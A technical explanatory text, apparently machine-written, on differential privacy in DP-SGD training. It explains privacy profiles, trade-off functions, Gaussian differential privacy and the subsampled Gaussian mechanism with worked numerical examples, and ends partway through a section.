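# Privacy profiles, trade-off functions and the subsampled Gaussian mechanism in DP-SGD

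## Differential privacy, DP-SGD and the adversary's test

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a randomised computation can depend on any single record in its input. In machine learning, the computation is the training of a model, a record might be a photograph, a patient's history or a stretch of text, and the output is the set of trained weights, which the developer may release publicly. The standard way to train a neural network under such a limit is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. DP-SGD changes ordinary training by capping the influence of each example on each update of the weights and adding random noise to the update.

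Researchers measure the protection by imagining an adversary who sees everything that training releases and tries to tell whether one particular record was in the data. Most of the mathematics of DP-SGD concerns how often that adversary can be right.

### What a trained model can reveal

A model's weights can store pieces of its training data in some form. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls this memorization and distinguishes it from extraction, where the model reproduces a stored piece in its output. Researchers usually require a near-verbatim match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, to claim extraction, since a shorter match may be coincidence. Cooper and co-workers extracted an entire *Harry Potter* novel, more than 300 pages long, from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public.

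Memorization can injure the copyright holder of a novel or the patient described in a medical record. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) built tests for models trained on health records because such models may memorize patient information even after hospitals have de-identified the records.

In membership inference, a more modest attack, the attacker already holds a record and wants to know only whether it was in the training set. This alone can be harmful. If a clinic trained a model on patients with one disease, membership amounts to a diagnosis. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 language models to run a strong version of the attack. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a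 random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The attack scored above 0.5 but below 0.7 when each model was trained with one pass over a dataset of the recommended size. Repetition helped the attacker. For one model of 44 million parameters, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

### Neighbouring datasets and the two parameters

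The formal definition compares two datasets that differ in one record, called neighbours. Under the add/remove relation, the default from here on, one dataset has the record and the other lacks it. Under the replace-one relation, both datasets have the same size, but one record is replaced with a different one. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing −1 with +1 changes it by 2. A guarantee at a given ε is therefore roughly twice as strong under replace-one, so two values of ε are directly comparable only if they use the same relation.

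A randomised algorithm M (a "mechanism", in the field's vocabulary) is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality has to hold in both directions, with the record in D or in D′.

Take ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and let S be the set of trained models that complete a certain sentence with a certain patient's diagnosis. Suppose training without that patient's record would produce such a model 1% of the time. The multiplier e^ε is about 2.718, so training with the record can produce one at most 2.72% of the time. At ε = 8 the multiplier is about 2,981, and the inequality gives no upper limit below 100% for an event with a 1% chance. It still limits rarer events, so one with a one-in-a-million chance without the record has at most about a 0.3% chance with it, including δ.

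The parameter δ covers outputs for which the bound on the ratio fails. Ponomareva and colleagues interpret δ using a worst-case mechanism that, with probability δ, outputs something that could appear only if the record were present. With a million records and δ = 0.00001, such a mechanism would expose ten people on average, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below one over the number of records. Gaussian noise has a finite ε for every positive δ, however small, so it does not fail this abruptly.

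Differential privacy does not hide general facts. A model may learn that a symptom predicts a disease, and this tells an attacker something about patients whose records were never in the data. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that if one person contributed up to 20 examples, a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example weakens to ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for that person.

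### The algorithm

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. The gradient of the loss on one example is a vector with one entry per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. One step of DP-SGD runs as follows.

1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N records enters it independently with probability q, the sampling rate. This is Poisson subsampling, and the batch size varies around an expected value L = qN.
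2. Compute the gradient g separately for each example in the batch, all at the current weights.
3. Clip each gradient to length at most C, the clipping norm, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). Short gradients pass unchanged, and long ones shrink to length C but keep their direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
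6. Divide by L, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the weights.

The algorithm repeats this T times. Sampling, summing the clipped vectors and adding noise make up the subsampled Gaussian mechanism, so one step of DP-SGD is one use of that mechanism followed by arithmetic that does not access the data. In step 2, the weights stay fixed across the batch. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) points out that if the weights changed between examples, a record would influence later gradients in the batch, and clipping its own gradient would no longer cap its total effect.

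The clipping norm C does not affect the privacy analysis, because the noise scales with it, but it matters a good deal for accuracy. A small C distorts the average gradient and may point it in the wrong direction, while a large C adds more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median norm of the unclipped gradients. A larger σ makes each update noisier but reduces the privacy loss per step, so training can run longer on the same privacy budget. More steps allow more learning but increase the total privacy loss. A larger q gives bigger batches, which reduces the noise in the average gradient because the noise is added once per batch and then divided by L. But each record is then used more often, which increases the privacy loss per step.

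On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues reached 98.3% accuracy without differential privacy. At δ = 10⁻⁵, they reached 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5.

Google has since applied the method to the full pretraining of a language model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, for a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. The huge batch makes the run possible by shrinking the noise. After division by L, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ C, and the noise vector across a billion entries has length about 0.04 C. In a test on roughly a million training samples, the team prompted the model with 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. They found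 no memorization in VaultGemma but some in every non-private Gemma model. Private training reduced accuracy on the ARC-Easy science questions, where VaultGemma scored 51.8%, about level with GPT-2 from 2019, and a non-private Gemma of the same size scored 71.3%.

### The adversary and its errors

The analysis of DP-SGD assumes an adversary that knows far more than a real attacker probably would. The adversary knows the contents of a target record and every other record in the dataset, but not whether the target is in the dataset. It also knows q, σ, C, T and the learning rate, and it sees the noisy update at every step. It does not know the noise or which batches, if any, included the target. Abadi and colleagues also let the adversary control the other records, which they think cannot be ruled out when the data is crowdsourced.

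A bound against an adversary who sees the starting weights and every noisy update also holds against someone who sees only the finished model or its answers, though that person may do much worse in practice. This is because the final weights are a function of the starting weights and the noisy updates, and no calculation on the output of a differentially private mechanism can weaken its guarantee.

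The adversary must choose between the hypotheses H0, that the record is absent, and H1, that it is present. A test is any rule that chooses one based on the observed updates. Its false positive rate α is the probability that it declares an absent record present, and its false negative rate β is the probability that it declares a present record absent. The true positive rate is 1 − β. Always answering "present" gives β = 0 but α = 1, so a test must be judged on both rates.

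Differential privacy limits how well any such test can perform, as Dong, Roth and Su (2019) explain in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. The definition holds for every set S of outputs, including the set on which a test answers "present", so a test with false positive rate α has a true positive rate of at most e^ε α + δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a test that wrongly answers "present" for 1% of absent records can correctly identify at most 2.72% of present ones.

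The likelihood ratio of an output is its probability density under H1 divided by its density under H0. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that among all tests with a given false positive rate, none has a lower false negative rate than the test that answers "present" when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, with a random choice at the threshold if needed to match the rate exactly. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Because the lemma covers every possible test, there is no need to analyze attacks one by one.

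### From a billion coordinates to one number

The likelihood ratio depends on a single number per step, even though an update has as many entries as the model has weights.

The adversary knows L and the learning rate, so it can recover the noisy sum from one noisy update. It also knows the current weights, so it can compute the clipped gradient of every other record. We can assume it also learns which of the other records entered the batch. A bound proved under this assumption is still valid, because extra information can only help the adversary. The adversary then subtracts those records' gradients from the noisy sum and divides by C. Under H0, the remainder is pure noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. Under H1, it is the same noise with probability 1 − q and that noise plus g/C with probability q, where g is the target's clipped gradient.

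We can rotate the coordinate axes so that the first one points along g. Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction has the same distribution after any rotation, and the target's whole contribution now falls on the first axis. On every other axis the remainder is noise with the same distribution under both hypotheses, independent of the first coordinate, so those densities cancel in the likelihood ratio. The best test therefore depends only on x, the projection of the remainder on the direction of g. In a model with two weights, if g/C = (0.6, 0.8) and the remainder is (0.9, −0.2), then x = 0.54 − 0.16 = 0.38.

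If g has the full length C, the adversary faces two distributions on a line:

- under H0, x follows P = N(0, σ²);
- under H1, x follows Q = (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²).

A shorter gradient moves the second bump from 1 towards 0 and makes the two cases harder to tell apart, so a full-length gradient is the worst case.

Abadi and colleagues used this reduction in a line of their proof. The appendix of *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) spells out the rotation, and *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) proves the reduction rigorously for Poisson batches by fixing the other records in the batch, rotating, and then shifting their sum to zero. A lemma in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (2024) extends the idea to contributions of random length. It shows that replacing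 a random vector with a random number that tends to be at least as large can only make the adversary's task easier.

Under replace-one adjacency, the worst case is a pair of records with opposite gradients. The adversary must then distinguish a Gaussian mixture whose second component is centered at −1 from one whose second component is centered at +1. According to van Dijk and Nguyen, fixed-size batches introduce the same factor of two, because a record that enters such a batch replaces another and can change the sum of clipped gradients by 2C.

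P and Q do not depend on the number of weights, so at the same q, σ and T, a model with a billion parameters has the same worst-case privacy guarantee as a model with ten. Model size does affect accuracy, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights.

### Why one pair is not enough

After T steps the adversary has T such numbers, and its best test combines them. Each threshold gives that test a different pair of error rates, so it takes a curve to describe the protection of the whole run. A single (ε, δ) pair gives only a loose bound on that curve.

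Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, measured the gap on a published image-classification run with σ = 9.4, q = 0.33 and 2,000 steps. At a false positive rate of 10%, the exact analysis bounds the adversary's true positive rate at 61%. The run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone gives a bound of 99.95%.

The larger figure comes from applying the definition to the answer "absent". A test gives that answer with probability 1 − α under H0 and β under H1, so 1 − α ≤ e^ε β + δ, and β can be as low as e^(−ε)(1 − α − δ). Working backwards from 99.95% gives an ε of about 7.5, for which e^ε is roughly 1,800. But the same (ε, δ) pair would also hold for a very different mechanism, in which nearly every output shifts the odds of membership by a factor of 1,800 in either direction. DP-SGD rarely produces evidence that strong, and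 the pair doesn't specify how rarely.

Dong and colleagues trace the problem to composition, the release of many mechanisms' outputs together. Even if an (ε, δ) pair describes each mechanism perfectly, in general no single pair perfectly describes their combination. A reader also cannot rank two runs by ε when their δ values differ, which is common because δ usually depends on dataset size. Gomez and colleagues give a realistic mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ that is more private in every respect than another with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A proper comparison requires δ at every ε or, equivalently, the lowest false negative rate at every false positive rate.

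## Privacy profiles and trade-off functions as two descriptions of one mechanism

Two neighbouring datasets differ in the presence of one record. A mechanism's output follows distribution A₀ if the record is absent and A₁ if it is present, and what an adversary can infer about the record depends only on how A₀ and A₁ differ. The privacy profile describes this difference as a curve of δ against ε, and the trade-off function describes it as a curve of the lowest false negative rate against the false positive rate. Either curve can be computed exactly from the other, so it makes sense to use whichever is easier for the task. Proofs about random batches are usually simpler with the profile, while the trade-off function directly gives the error rates of an attack.

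### The privacy profile

The definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy covers every set S of outputs. For a fixed ε, the smallest δ that works for this pair of datasets, with the record present on the left of the inequality, is the largest value of A₁(S) − e^ε A₀(S) over all sets S. Finding the best S is easy. An output increases the difference if its density under A₁ is more than e^ε times its density under A₀, so S should contain exactly those outputs. Writing κ for e^ε, the largest value is

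H_κ(A₁‖A₀) = ∫ (A₁(x) − κA₀(x))₊ dx,

where (u)₊ means u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the hockey-stick divergence of order κ. The name comes from the graph of (u − κ)₊, which is flat up to κ and then rises in a straight line.

Barthe and Olmedo, who were working on the formal verification of programs, showed in 2013 that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-private exactly when this divergence is at most δ for all neighbouring datasets. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, brought the result into the analysis of algorithms and introduced the privacy profile:

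δ(ε) = the largest value of H_κ(M(D)‖M(D′)), with κ = e^ε, over all neighbouring D and D′ in either order.

The mechanism M is (ε, δ)-private for every point on or above this curve and for no point below it.

Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2020), in *Privacy Profiles and Amplification by Subsampling*, work out several examples. In randomised response, a person holds a private bit, reports it truthfully with probability p and reports the opposite otherwise. The privacy profile is δ(ε) = (p − e^ε(1 − p))₊. With p = 0.731, δ falls from 0.462 at ε = 0 to zero at ε = 1 and stays there. By contrast, a mechanism that publishes one of n records at random has δ = 1/n at every ε, because it publishes the target's record with probability 1/n, and the adversary then knows for certain that the record was in the data.

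Every privacy profile falls or stays level as ε grows. Balle and colleagues also prove that it is convex when plotted against e^ε, so the straight line between two known points on that plot is an upper bound on the profile between them.

### The trade-off function

The trade-off function f(α) is the lowest false negative rate β that any test can reach with a false positive rate of at most α. A larger f means more privacy. Dong and colleagues define a mechanism as f-differentially private (f-DP) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets in either order, the lowest false negative rate is at least f(α) at every α.

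Dong, Roth and Su trace the idea of treating differential privacy as a limit on hypothesis tests to Wasserman and Zhou's *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (2010), and they name later work by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath on composition as their direct inspiration. In *Rejoinder* (2021), their reply to comments on the original paper, they stress that the test is a thought experiment. Nobody has to run it, so one can analyze it on paper even when the algorithm is complicated.

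A function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] is the trade-off function of some pair of distributions exactly when it is convex, continuous, non-increasing and at most 1 − α. Most of these conditions have simple explanations:

- **Non-increasing.** An adversary who may make more false positives can still use any test that makes fewer.
- **At most 1 − α.** An adversary can ignore the output and answer "present" with probability α. This misses a present record with probability 1 − α.
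- **Convex.** An adversary can flip a coin to choose between two tests, which gives any pair of error rates on the straight line between theirs. The best curve therefore never rises above a line joining two of its points.

The first three conditions already imply continuity everywhere except at α = 0, so the fourth only rules out a jump there.

The line f(α) = 1 − α represents perfect privacy. A mechanism reaches it only if A₀ and A₁ are identical, so the adversary can do no better than guess. The quantity 1 − f(0) is the probability that the output proves the record's presence. It is also the limit of the hockey-stick divergence H_κ(A₁‖A₀) as ε → ∞.

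### Converting one curve into the other

Let S be the set of outputs on which a test answers "present". Then A₀(S) = α and A₁(S) = 1 − β, so

A₁(S) − e^ε A₀(S) = 1 − β − e^ε α.

The profile needs the largest value of the left side over all sets. On the right side, this means using the lowest β available at each α, which is f(α), and then choosing the best α:

δ(ε) = sup over α of 1 − f(α) − e^ε α.

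This operation is a convex conjugate, and Dong and colleagues write the formula as δ(ε) = 1 + f\*(−e^ε), where f\* is the conjugate of f.

For the reverse conversion, rearrange the same formula. Since δ(ε) is at least 1 − f(α) − e^ε α for every α,

f(α) ≥ 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε α.

On a graph of β against α, the trade-off function f never goes below the line with intercept 1 − δ(ε) and slope −e^ε. Because δ(ε) is the smallest valid δ, f also touches this line, so the line is a supporting line of f. Each value of ε gives a supporting line with a different slope. A convex function is the upper envelope of its supporting lines, so f(α) is the highest value that any of these lines takes at α.

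When the guarantee is the same with the two datasets swapped, each pair also gives a second line, the reflection of the first in the diagonal α = β. The envelope is then

f(α) = sup over ε ≥ 0 of max{0, 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ(ε) − α)}.

The graph also shows why a single (ε, δ) pair is a poor summary. One pair gives only three straight segments: a steep one down from height 1 − δ, a shallow one down to α = 1 − δ, and a flat one along the axis. The two sloping segments meet where both error rates equal (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, both rates are 0.034% at that corner, so the pair does not rule out an adversary who is almost never wrong. Gomez and colleagues calculate that a Gaussian mechanism with exactly this pair has μ = 1.67, where μ is the inverse of the noise multiplier. The best test with equal error rates against this mechanism is wrong about 20% of the time.

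### The Gaussian mechanism in full

The plain Gaussian mechanism adds noise to a sum without first drawing a random batch. In units of the clipping norm, a record whose contribution has the maximum norm moves the sum by 1, so A₀ = N(0, σ²) and A₁ = N(1, σ²). Dividing the output by σ loses no information and turns the pair into N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1), with μ = 1/σ.

The likelihood ratio of an output x is exp(μx − μ²/2). It increases with x, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best test answers "present" when x exceeds some threshold t. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The test has

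- a false positive rate α = 1 − Φ(t), so t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α);
- a false negative rate β = Φ(t − μ).

Substituting the first into the second gives the trade-off function

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A mechanism is μ-Gaussian differentially private, or μ-GDP, if it is f-DP with f = G_μ.

For the profile, we need the outputs whose likelihood ratio exceeds e^ε. These are the values of x above ε/μ + μ/2. Their probability is Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) under A₁ and Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2) under A₀, so

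δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Balle and Wang published this exact formula in 2018. With μ = 1 and ε = 1, it gives Φ(−0.5) − e · Φ(−1.5) = 0.3085 − 2.718 × 0.0668 ≈ 0.127. The table shows several points on the profile for μ = 1 and the test at which each supporting line touches the trade-off function.

| ε | δ(ε) | False positive rate at the touching point | True positive rate at the touching point |
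|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 0.127 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.62% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.023% | 0.62% |

At ε = 0, δ equals the adversarial advantage, which is the largest gap any test can achieve between its true and false positive rates. Larger values of ε correspond to tests with lower false positive rates.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the exact formula limits the true positive rate to 9.2%. A report on this mechanism would probably quote ε ≈ 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and that pair alone allows a true positive rate of 80%. Adding the pair for ε = 1 lowers the limit to 15.4%, and then adding the pair for ε = 2 lowers it to 9.5%. The envelope of the three lines given by these pairs comes close to the exact curve at this point, though other lines are needed at other false positive rates.

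For the Gaussian mechanism, δ is smaller than the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε, although many people treat the two as equal. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. With μ = 1 and the record present, the loss exceeds 1 with probability Φ(−0.5), or 30.9%, but δ at ε = 1 is only 12.7%. The difference arises because the Gaussian formula for δ subtracts e^ε times the probability of the same outputs when the record is absent, so an output whose loss is only slightly above ε adds very little to δ. Keeping the probability that the loss exceeds ε at or below δ is therefore sufficient for (ε, δ)-privacy, but not necessary.

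Older analyses of the Gaussian mechanism used bounds of this type. The textbook version, which holds for ε below 1, is δ ≤ 1.25 exp(−ε²σ²/2). For σ = 1 and ε just under 1 it gives about 0.76, six times the exact value.

Because the profile is convex in e^ε, an analyst who knows only a few points can bound δ between them by interpolation. Suppose the analyst knows only the pairs for ε = 1 and ε = 2 in the table. The value ε = 1.62 is halfway between them on the e^ε scale, so the average of the two δ values, 0.074, is a valid bound there. The exact value is 0.045. Without convexity, the analyst could only reuse the value at ε = 1, which is 0.127.

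Glasserman (2026), in *Privacy Profiles under Tradeoff Composition*, points out that the Gaussian profile is the Black–Scholes price of a call option at zero interest, with e^ε as the strike price and μ as the total volatility. A call option pays the amount by which the asset's price exceeds the strike, or nothing if it doesn't, which is the hockey-stick function applied to a price instead of a likelihood ratio.

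### Asymmetric curves

The Gaussian trade-off function is symmetric about the diagonal, so showing that a record is present is exactly as hard as showing that it is absent. Many mechanisms lack this symmetry, including the subsampled Gaussian, where a record left out of the batch has no effect on the output.

Suppose a clinic's mechanism publishes a patient's record with probability 10% if the clinic holds it, and otherwise publishes nothing. A published record proves that the clinic holds it, but publishing nothing is only weak evidence of absence, because it is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as likely when the record is absent. A test that answers "present" only when it sees the record has a false positive rate of α = 0 and a false negative rate of β = 0.9. The adversary can reduce β further only by sometimes answering "present" when nothing is published, so the trade-off function is the line f(α)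 = 0.9(1 − α). Swapping the hypotheses swaps the two error rates, which reflects the curve across the diagonal. Dong and colleagues write the reflected curve as f⁻¹, which here is 1 − α/0.9 until it reaches zero at α = 0.9.

The two orders also have different hockey-stick divergences. If the left side of the privacy inequality uses the dataset with the record, the divergence is 0.1 at every ε ≥ 0. If it uses the dataset without the record, the divergence falls from 0.1 at ε = 0 to zero at about ε = 0.105.

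Differential privacy has to hold in both orders, so the analyst needs one symmetric guarantee. With profiles, the analyst takes the larger δ at each ε, which in the clinic example is 0.1 throughout. With trade-off functions, the analyst would take the lower of the two curves at each α, but the result may not be a trade-off function because, as *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) notes, the pointwise lowest of several trade-off functions need not be convex. In the clinic example, the lower curve is not convex at α = 0.47. The analyst therefore replaces it with the largest convex function that lies below it, which is the line 0.9 − α until it reaches zero. This is the curve for ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, so it agrees with the profile.

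The combined curve is valid but slightly pessimistic. At a false positive rate of 47.4%, it allows a false negative rate of 42.6%, while the best real test has a false negative rate of 47.4% in either order. It is therefore better to keep the two orders separate for as long as possible. Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function*, do this for mechanisms that use random batches by calculating separately for adding and removing a record, then taking the larger δ at the end.

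Symmetrisation can also strengthen a guarantee. Suppose an analyst has proved that an asymmetric curve f holds for every neighbouring pair in both orders. Swapping the order of a pair reflects its true curve, so that curve must lie on or above f⁻¹ as well as f. Dong and colleagues conclude that the mechanism satisfies the stronger guarantee max{f, f⁻¹}, which is always a symmetric trade-off function. This result does not apply to the clinic's mechanism, because its f holds in only one order.

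#### Negative ε

Differential privacy normally uses ε ≥ 0, which gives supporting lines with slopes of −1 or steeper. These lines describe only the left part of a trade-off function. Describing the right part, where the curve is shallower, requires κ between 0 and 1, and therefore negative ε.

In the clinic example, the whole trade-off function has slope −0.9. The best bound from the lines with ε ≥ 0 is 0.9 − α, which is too low everywhere except at α = 0. The line for κ = 0.9, or ε = −0.105, matches the function exactly.

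Negative values of ε for one order contain the same information as positive values for the other. The integral of A₁ − κA₀ is 1 − κ, and it equals the integral of its positive part minus the integral of its negative part. The positive part gives H_κ(A₁‖A₀), and the negative part gives κH_{1/κ}(A₀‖A₁). Hence

H_κ(A₁‖A₀) = 1 − κ + κ H_{1/κ}(A₀‖A₁).

If the profile is symmetric, the values for ε ≥ 0 are enough. Otherwise an analyst needs either both orders or the full range of κ.

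Thresholds below 1 matter when an adversary combines two outputs. Suppose the first output has a likelihood ratio of 5 and the overall threshold e^ε is 3. The second output's likelihood ratio then only has to exceed 3/5, so the calculation uses κ = 0.6 even though the final ε is positive. Zhu and colleagues defined worst cases using only κ ≥ 1 in an earlier version of their paper, a subtle problem that their reviewers caught.

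### Many datasets, one curve

Different neighbouring pairs of datasets may be the worst case for a mechanism at different values of ε. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a mechanism counts how many records would have to change before one more change could alter the answer to a query. It adds noise to this count, publishes the exact answer if the noisy count is high enough, and otherwise publishes nothing. For pairs far from a change in the answer, only the noisy count leaks information, and this leak has a finite ε with δ = 0. For pairs where a single change alters the answer, the mechanism publishes a revealing answer with a small probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. The first type of pair determines the profile at small ε and the second at large ε, so no single pair is the worst case at every ε.

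The solution is a dominating pair, meaning two distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart, at every κ ≥ 0, as the mechanism's outputs on any neighbouring datasets. Zhu and colleagues prove that every mechanism has a dominating pair that matches its profile exactly, even if no pair of neighbouring datasets does. They also construct such a pair from the profile, using two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, one of them uniform. The reduction to a single number that works for DP-SGD is therefore possible for every mechanism.

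### When one mechanism is more private than another

If the trade-off function of one mechanism lies on or above that of another at every α, then every adversary, whatever balance of errors it prefers, does at least as well against the second mechanism. In terms of privacy profiles, the first mechanism's δ is no larger than the second's at every ε.

David Blackwell proved in 1950 that one pair of distributions has a trade-off function on or above another's exactly when a randomised procedure that does not depend on which hypothesis is true can turn the second pair into the first. Statisticians call this ordering the Blackwell order. For example, adding independent Gaussian noise with variance 3 to the output of a mechanism with σ = 1 gives the output of a mechanism with σ = 2. Anyone who can attack the second mechanism can therefore attack the first equally well by adding the noise themselves.

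Plain Gaussian mechanisms are always comparable, because G_μ falls at every α strictly between 0 and 1 as μ increases. This explains the earlier example from Gomez and colleagues. The mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1.26, and the one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31. At ε = 6, the first has a δ of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, less than half that of the second. At a false positive rate of 10%, the best attack finds 49% of present records against the first mechanism and 51% against the second. The first mechanism is therefore slightly more private, even though its stated ε is larger.

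Other mechanisms have curves that cross, and then neither is more private overall. Compare a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 to randomised response with p = 0.731, which satisfies ε = 1 with δ = 0:

| | Gaussian, μ = 1 | Randomised response, p = 0.731 |
|---|---|---|
| δ at ε = 0 | 0.383 | 0.462 |
| δ at ε = 1 | 0.127 | 0 |
| Error rate of the best test with equal errors | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | 9.2% | 2.7% |

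The profiles cross near ε = 0.7. The Gaussian mechanism protects better against an adversary who wants to be right as often as possible when presence and absence are equally likely, while randomised response protects better against one who must avoid false accusations. The choice between them depends on which adversary matters more, so it can't be reduced to comparing a single number.

### What Rényi summaries lose

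Many analyses of DP-SGD use another curve, based on the Rényi divergence. For an order t > 1, it is

D_t(A₁‖A₀) = log E[(A₁(x)/A₀(x))^t] / (t − 1),

where x follows A₀. Rényi differential privacy puts an upper bound on this divergence at each order, for all neighbouring datasets. Its attraction is that the bounds for successive mechanisms simply add up, which neither the profile nor the trade-off function allows.

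Balle and colleagues show that, for a single pair of distributions, if the exact Rényi divergences at all orders are finite, they determine the distribution of the privacy loss and therefore the whole privacy profile. An analyst who has only an upper bound on the divergences loses information, because the analysis must cover every mechanism that satisfies the bound.

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this with the two mechanisms in the table above. The Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 has a Rényi divergence of exactly t/2 at every order t, and randomised response with p = 0.731 stays within the same bound. Any (ε, δ) guarantee that follows from the bound must therefore hold for both mechanisms. At δ = 0.3, randomised response needs an ε of at least 0.471, so no conversion formula can derive a smaller ε from the bound, although the Gaussian mechanism has ε = 0.277.

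The same example shows that Rényi divergences can rank one mechanism as more private than another even when neither is more private against every test. Randomised response has a Rényi divergence no larger than the Gaussian mechanism's at every order t, yet the test with equal error rates has a lower error against it. Dong and colleagues explain that any sensible measure of privacy must agree with the Blackwell order wherever that order ranks two mechanisms, but that Rényi divergences and single (ε, δ) pairs also rank some mechanisms whose trade-off functions cross.

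Some Rényi divergences are also infinite even when the profile is well behaved. For two Gaussians centred at zero with variances 2 and 1, the divergence of the first from the second is infinite at every order from 2 upwards, but the pair still has a useful δ at each ε.

Gomez and colleagues measured how much information a summary loses for the image-classification run with σ = 9.4. They calculated how far the exact trade-off function would have to shift, by equal amounts down and to the left, before no part of it lay above the curve implied by the summary. The shift was 0.208 for the full Rényi curve and 0.217 for the single (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵. Both are large, since the graph's axes run from 0 to 1. The Rényi figure may overstate the unavoidable loss, because the team used a fast approximate conversion instead of the optimal one.

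## One step of the subsampled Gaussian mechanism

The adversary reduces one noisy update to a single number y, which follows P = N(0, σ²) if the record is absent and Q = (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²) if it is present. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) show in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* that a list of zeros and the same list with a single 1 added produce these distributions, and that no other add/remove neighbours are easier to tell apart, in either order. A calculation on P and Q therefore gives the exact privacy of one step.

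The examples below use q = 0.01 and σ = 1.

### The best test and its trade-off function

At an output y, the density of N(1, σ²) is exp((2y − 1)/(2σ²)) times the density of N(0, σ²). Q puts weight q on the first and 1 − q on the second, so the likelihood ratio is

Q(y)/P(y) = 1 − q + q · exp((2y − 1)/(2σ²)).

This ratio increases with y, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best test answers "present" when y exceeds a threshold, as with the plain Gaussian mechanism. Sampling weakens the evidence that a given y provides. In the example, y = 3 is about 12 times as likely with the record in the batch as without it, but the ratio of Q to P is only 1.11, because the record probably missed the batch even if it is in the dataset. The ratio reaches 2 only when y is about 5.1. If the record is in the dataset, y exceeds that value in about 3.5 steps out of ten million.

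Take a threshold t. The false positive rate is α = 1 − Φ(t/σ). If the record is present but missed the batch, which has probability 1 − q, the test fails to find it with probability 1 − α. If the record entered the batch, the test faces the plain Gaussian problem and fails with probability G_{1/σ}(α). Hence

f_q(α) = q · G_{1/σ}(α) + (1 − q)(1 − α).

f_q is a weighted average of the Gaussian trade-off curve and the diagonal, which represents perfect privacy. When q is small, nearly all the weight is on the diagonal. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best test against the mechanism without sampling detects 9.2% of the records that are present. With sampling at q = 0.01, the best test detects 0.01 × 9.2% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.08%. An adversary who ignored the output would detect 1%.

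The same argument works when the noise is not Gaussian. For any two distributions A₀ and A₁ of the unsampled mechanism, the ratio after sampling is 1 − q + q · A₁/A₀. This rises with A₁/A₀, so the same tests remain best and the same averaging applies. Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding rule for dominating pairs, that if A₀ and A₁ dominate a mechanism when a record is added, then A₀ and (1 − q)A₀ + qA₁ dominate the mechanism run on a Poisson batch.

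### The profile in each direction

We write δ_G(ε) for the privacy profile of the plain Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/σ. For the subsampled mechanism, we must calculate the hockey-stick divergence in both directions, because swapping P and Q changes it.

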